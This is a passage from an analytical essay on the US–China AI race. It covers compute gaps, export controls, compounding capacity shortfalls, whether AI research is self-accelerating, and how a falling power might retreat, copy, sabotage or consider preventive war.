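The difference in computing capacity is larger. In Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, which cover only a sample of the world's large AI computing clusters, about 75% of capacity was in the United States and 15% in China. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so electricity does not explain the gap. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales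 of the H200, which was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. But in its August 2026 revenue forecast, Nvidia still assumed no data-centre sales to China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*.

The gap between American and Chinese AI doesn't prove that authoritarian rule holds back AI, because the chip controls could explain some or all of it. The United States is also richer, started earlier and has more money to invest in private companies. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the lead with about a fifth of the computing capacity, which could support the opposite argument. Both arguments rest on a comparison of only two countries.

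### Why a few months could matter

A delay of a few months makes little difference in an economy that grows slowly. If capacity grows by 3% a year, a country four months behind its rival has about 1% less of it. If capacity doubles every year, the same delay leaves the country with about 21% less (1 − 2^(−1/3) = 0.21). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year.

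| Growth in capacity | Shortfall, four months behind | Shortfall, seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1% | 2% |
| 15% a year | 5% | 8% |
| Doubles each year | 21% | 33% |
| 3.3 times each year | 33% | 50% |
| Ten times each year | 54% | 74% |

If a country's AI capacity grew 3.3-fold a year and was seven months behind its rival's, the country would have about half its rival's capacity. That proportion would stay the same as long as the delay and the growth rate did, but it would fall if growth sped up. The Soviet Union remained a superpower despite being more than a decade behind in some kinds of computing. A state more than a decade behind in AI could have negligible capacity compared with its rival if the rival's had doubled each year.

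Capacity of this kind doesn't translate directly into wealth or military strength. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A rival far ahead in software could therefore be only slightly ahead in missiles. Cunningham and colleagues think small differences between countries in technical skill could still lead to large differences in power.

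### Does AI research feed on itself yet?

How fast AI grows may depend increasingly on how much of the research AI does. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that would keep speeding up even with no increase in researchers or chips. It requires that the product of three quantities be greater than 1:

(return to research effort) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (better AI gained from better algorithms)

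They measure AI with Epoch AI's capabilities index. Based on existing data, they set the return to research effort at 1 and the effect of better algorithms on AI at 6.5. A one-point rise in the index would then have to increase research effort by about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%.

To test whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers recently reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. The paper concludes that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, especially since the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

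However, the gain per point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper and work at the research organisation METR call their estimates very loose and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration (METR 2026).

METR also tested whether AI can do this research by itself. According to The Decoder, six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speedup. The models started from a version that was already highly optimised and made only small contributions. The test covered one narrow task, where most of the easy gains were gone.

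More capable AI might not be enough to keep AI progress accelerating. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), more capable AI can do more of the research, but only AI that is more efficient to run increases the number of AI researchers a company can run. If that number stops growing, progress slows again.

A country's openness could matter too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that organisations that share improvements can together reach the point where progress feeds on itself, even if none of them could alone. To use invented numbers, suppose each improvement at a laboratory leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.2 at each of two partners. Together they get 1.1 new improvements from each old one, so progress accelerates. A laboratory that is cut off gets only 0.7, so its progress fades. A state secured by AI that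 isolated its researchers to keep out foreign ideas could miss the acceleration, much as the Soviet Union missed the joint ventures of the 1980s. It could also miss out if its rivals kept their improvements secret.

### What a falling power might do

A state secured by AI that was falling behind its rivals could retreat, as the Soviet Union did, and nuclear weapons might still make that retreat safe. In an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or stop all its missiles. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off the internet.

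Retreat would also be less dangerous for the rulers at home. The loss of Eastern Europe encouraged Soviet republics to leave, but rulers with dependable control could give up allies without losing provinces. But they would feel less pressure to retreat, because shortages like those that frightened Soviet leaders could not bring them down.

A state that fell behind might try to copy its rivals. Copying AI software is much easier than copying an IBM computer was for the Soviet Union, because a stolen model works at once if the thief has suitable chips. A company can also train its own model on a better model's answers. Copying would reduce the gap in quality but not in computing capacity, so the state would run fewer copies of the model than its rivals. It would also have to keep copying, since each model would soon be out of date.

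Sabotage would slow the leader down. If a state's capacity doubles every year, a four-month delay leaves it with 21% less than it would otherwise have had, so a successful attack on a data centre or a chip factory could be very valuable to a rival. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links make economies vulnerable, because damage to one essential part can hold back everything else. The RAND collection summarises the defence analyst Karl Mueller's warning that the victim might not be able to prove who was behind a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. Threats of retaliation would then do little to deter such attacks, and an attacker who wrongly expected to stay hidden could start a war.

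The fast pace of AI could also strengthen the case for preventive war. In the earlier example without nuclear weapons, war was worth 40 points to the declining state if fought now and 20 if fought in ten years. Suppose each year of peace adds 2 points. Waiting ten years is then worth 40 points, the same as attacking now. If the same decline takes only one year, waiting is worth 22 points, while attacking now is still worth 40.

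Nuclear weapons reversed this result by making war now worth −60 points, while a state that handed over the whole prize lost nothing else. But that assumed the declining state would be safe after giving way. If its leaders thought they would then face more than a 6% chance of a disarming attack, in which they would lose 1,000 points, fighting now would look better than waiting. Building more missiles or better-hidden ones would be a less damaging response than war, if there were time.

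Mueller stresses that what leaders believe about AI matters as much as what it can do. Even if Fearon is right that AGI cannot disarm a nuclear power, a frightened government may attack because it thinks otherwise. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that leaders who expect to lose their deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". He thinks a fast race makes this more likely, because competitors cut corners on safety. The political scientist Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has progressed, and argues that a faster and more open race could be safer.

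The leading country could lower the risk by making its data centres harder to attack, or by threatening to retaliate. Mueller also suggests rewards for restraint, such as sharing some of the technology. Sharing would give the weaker country a reason to wait, but that country would have to trust the leader to keep sharing once the leader had nothing to fear from it.
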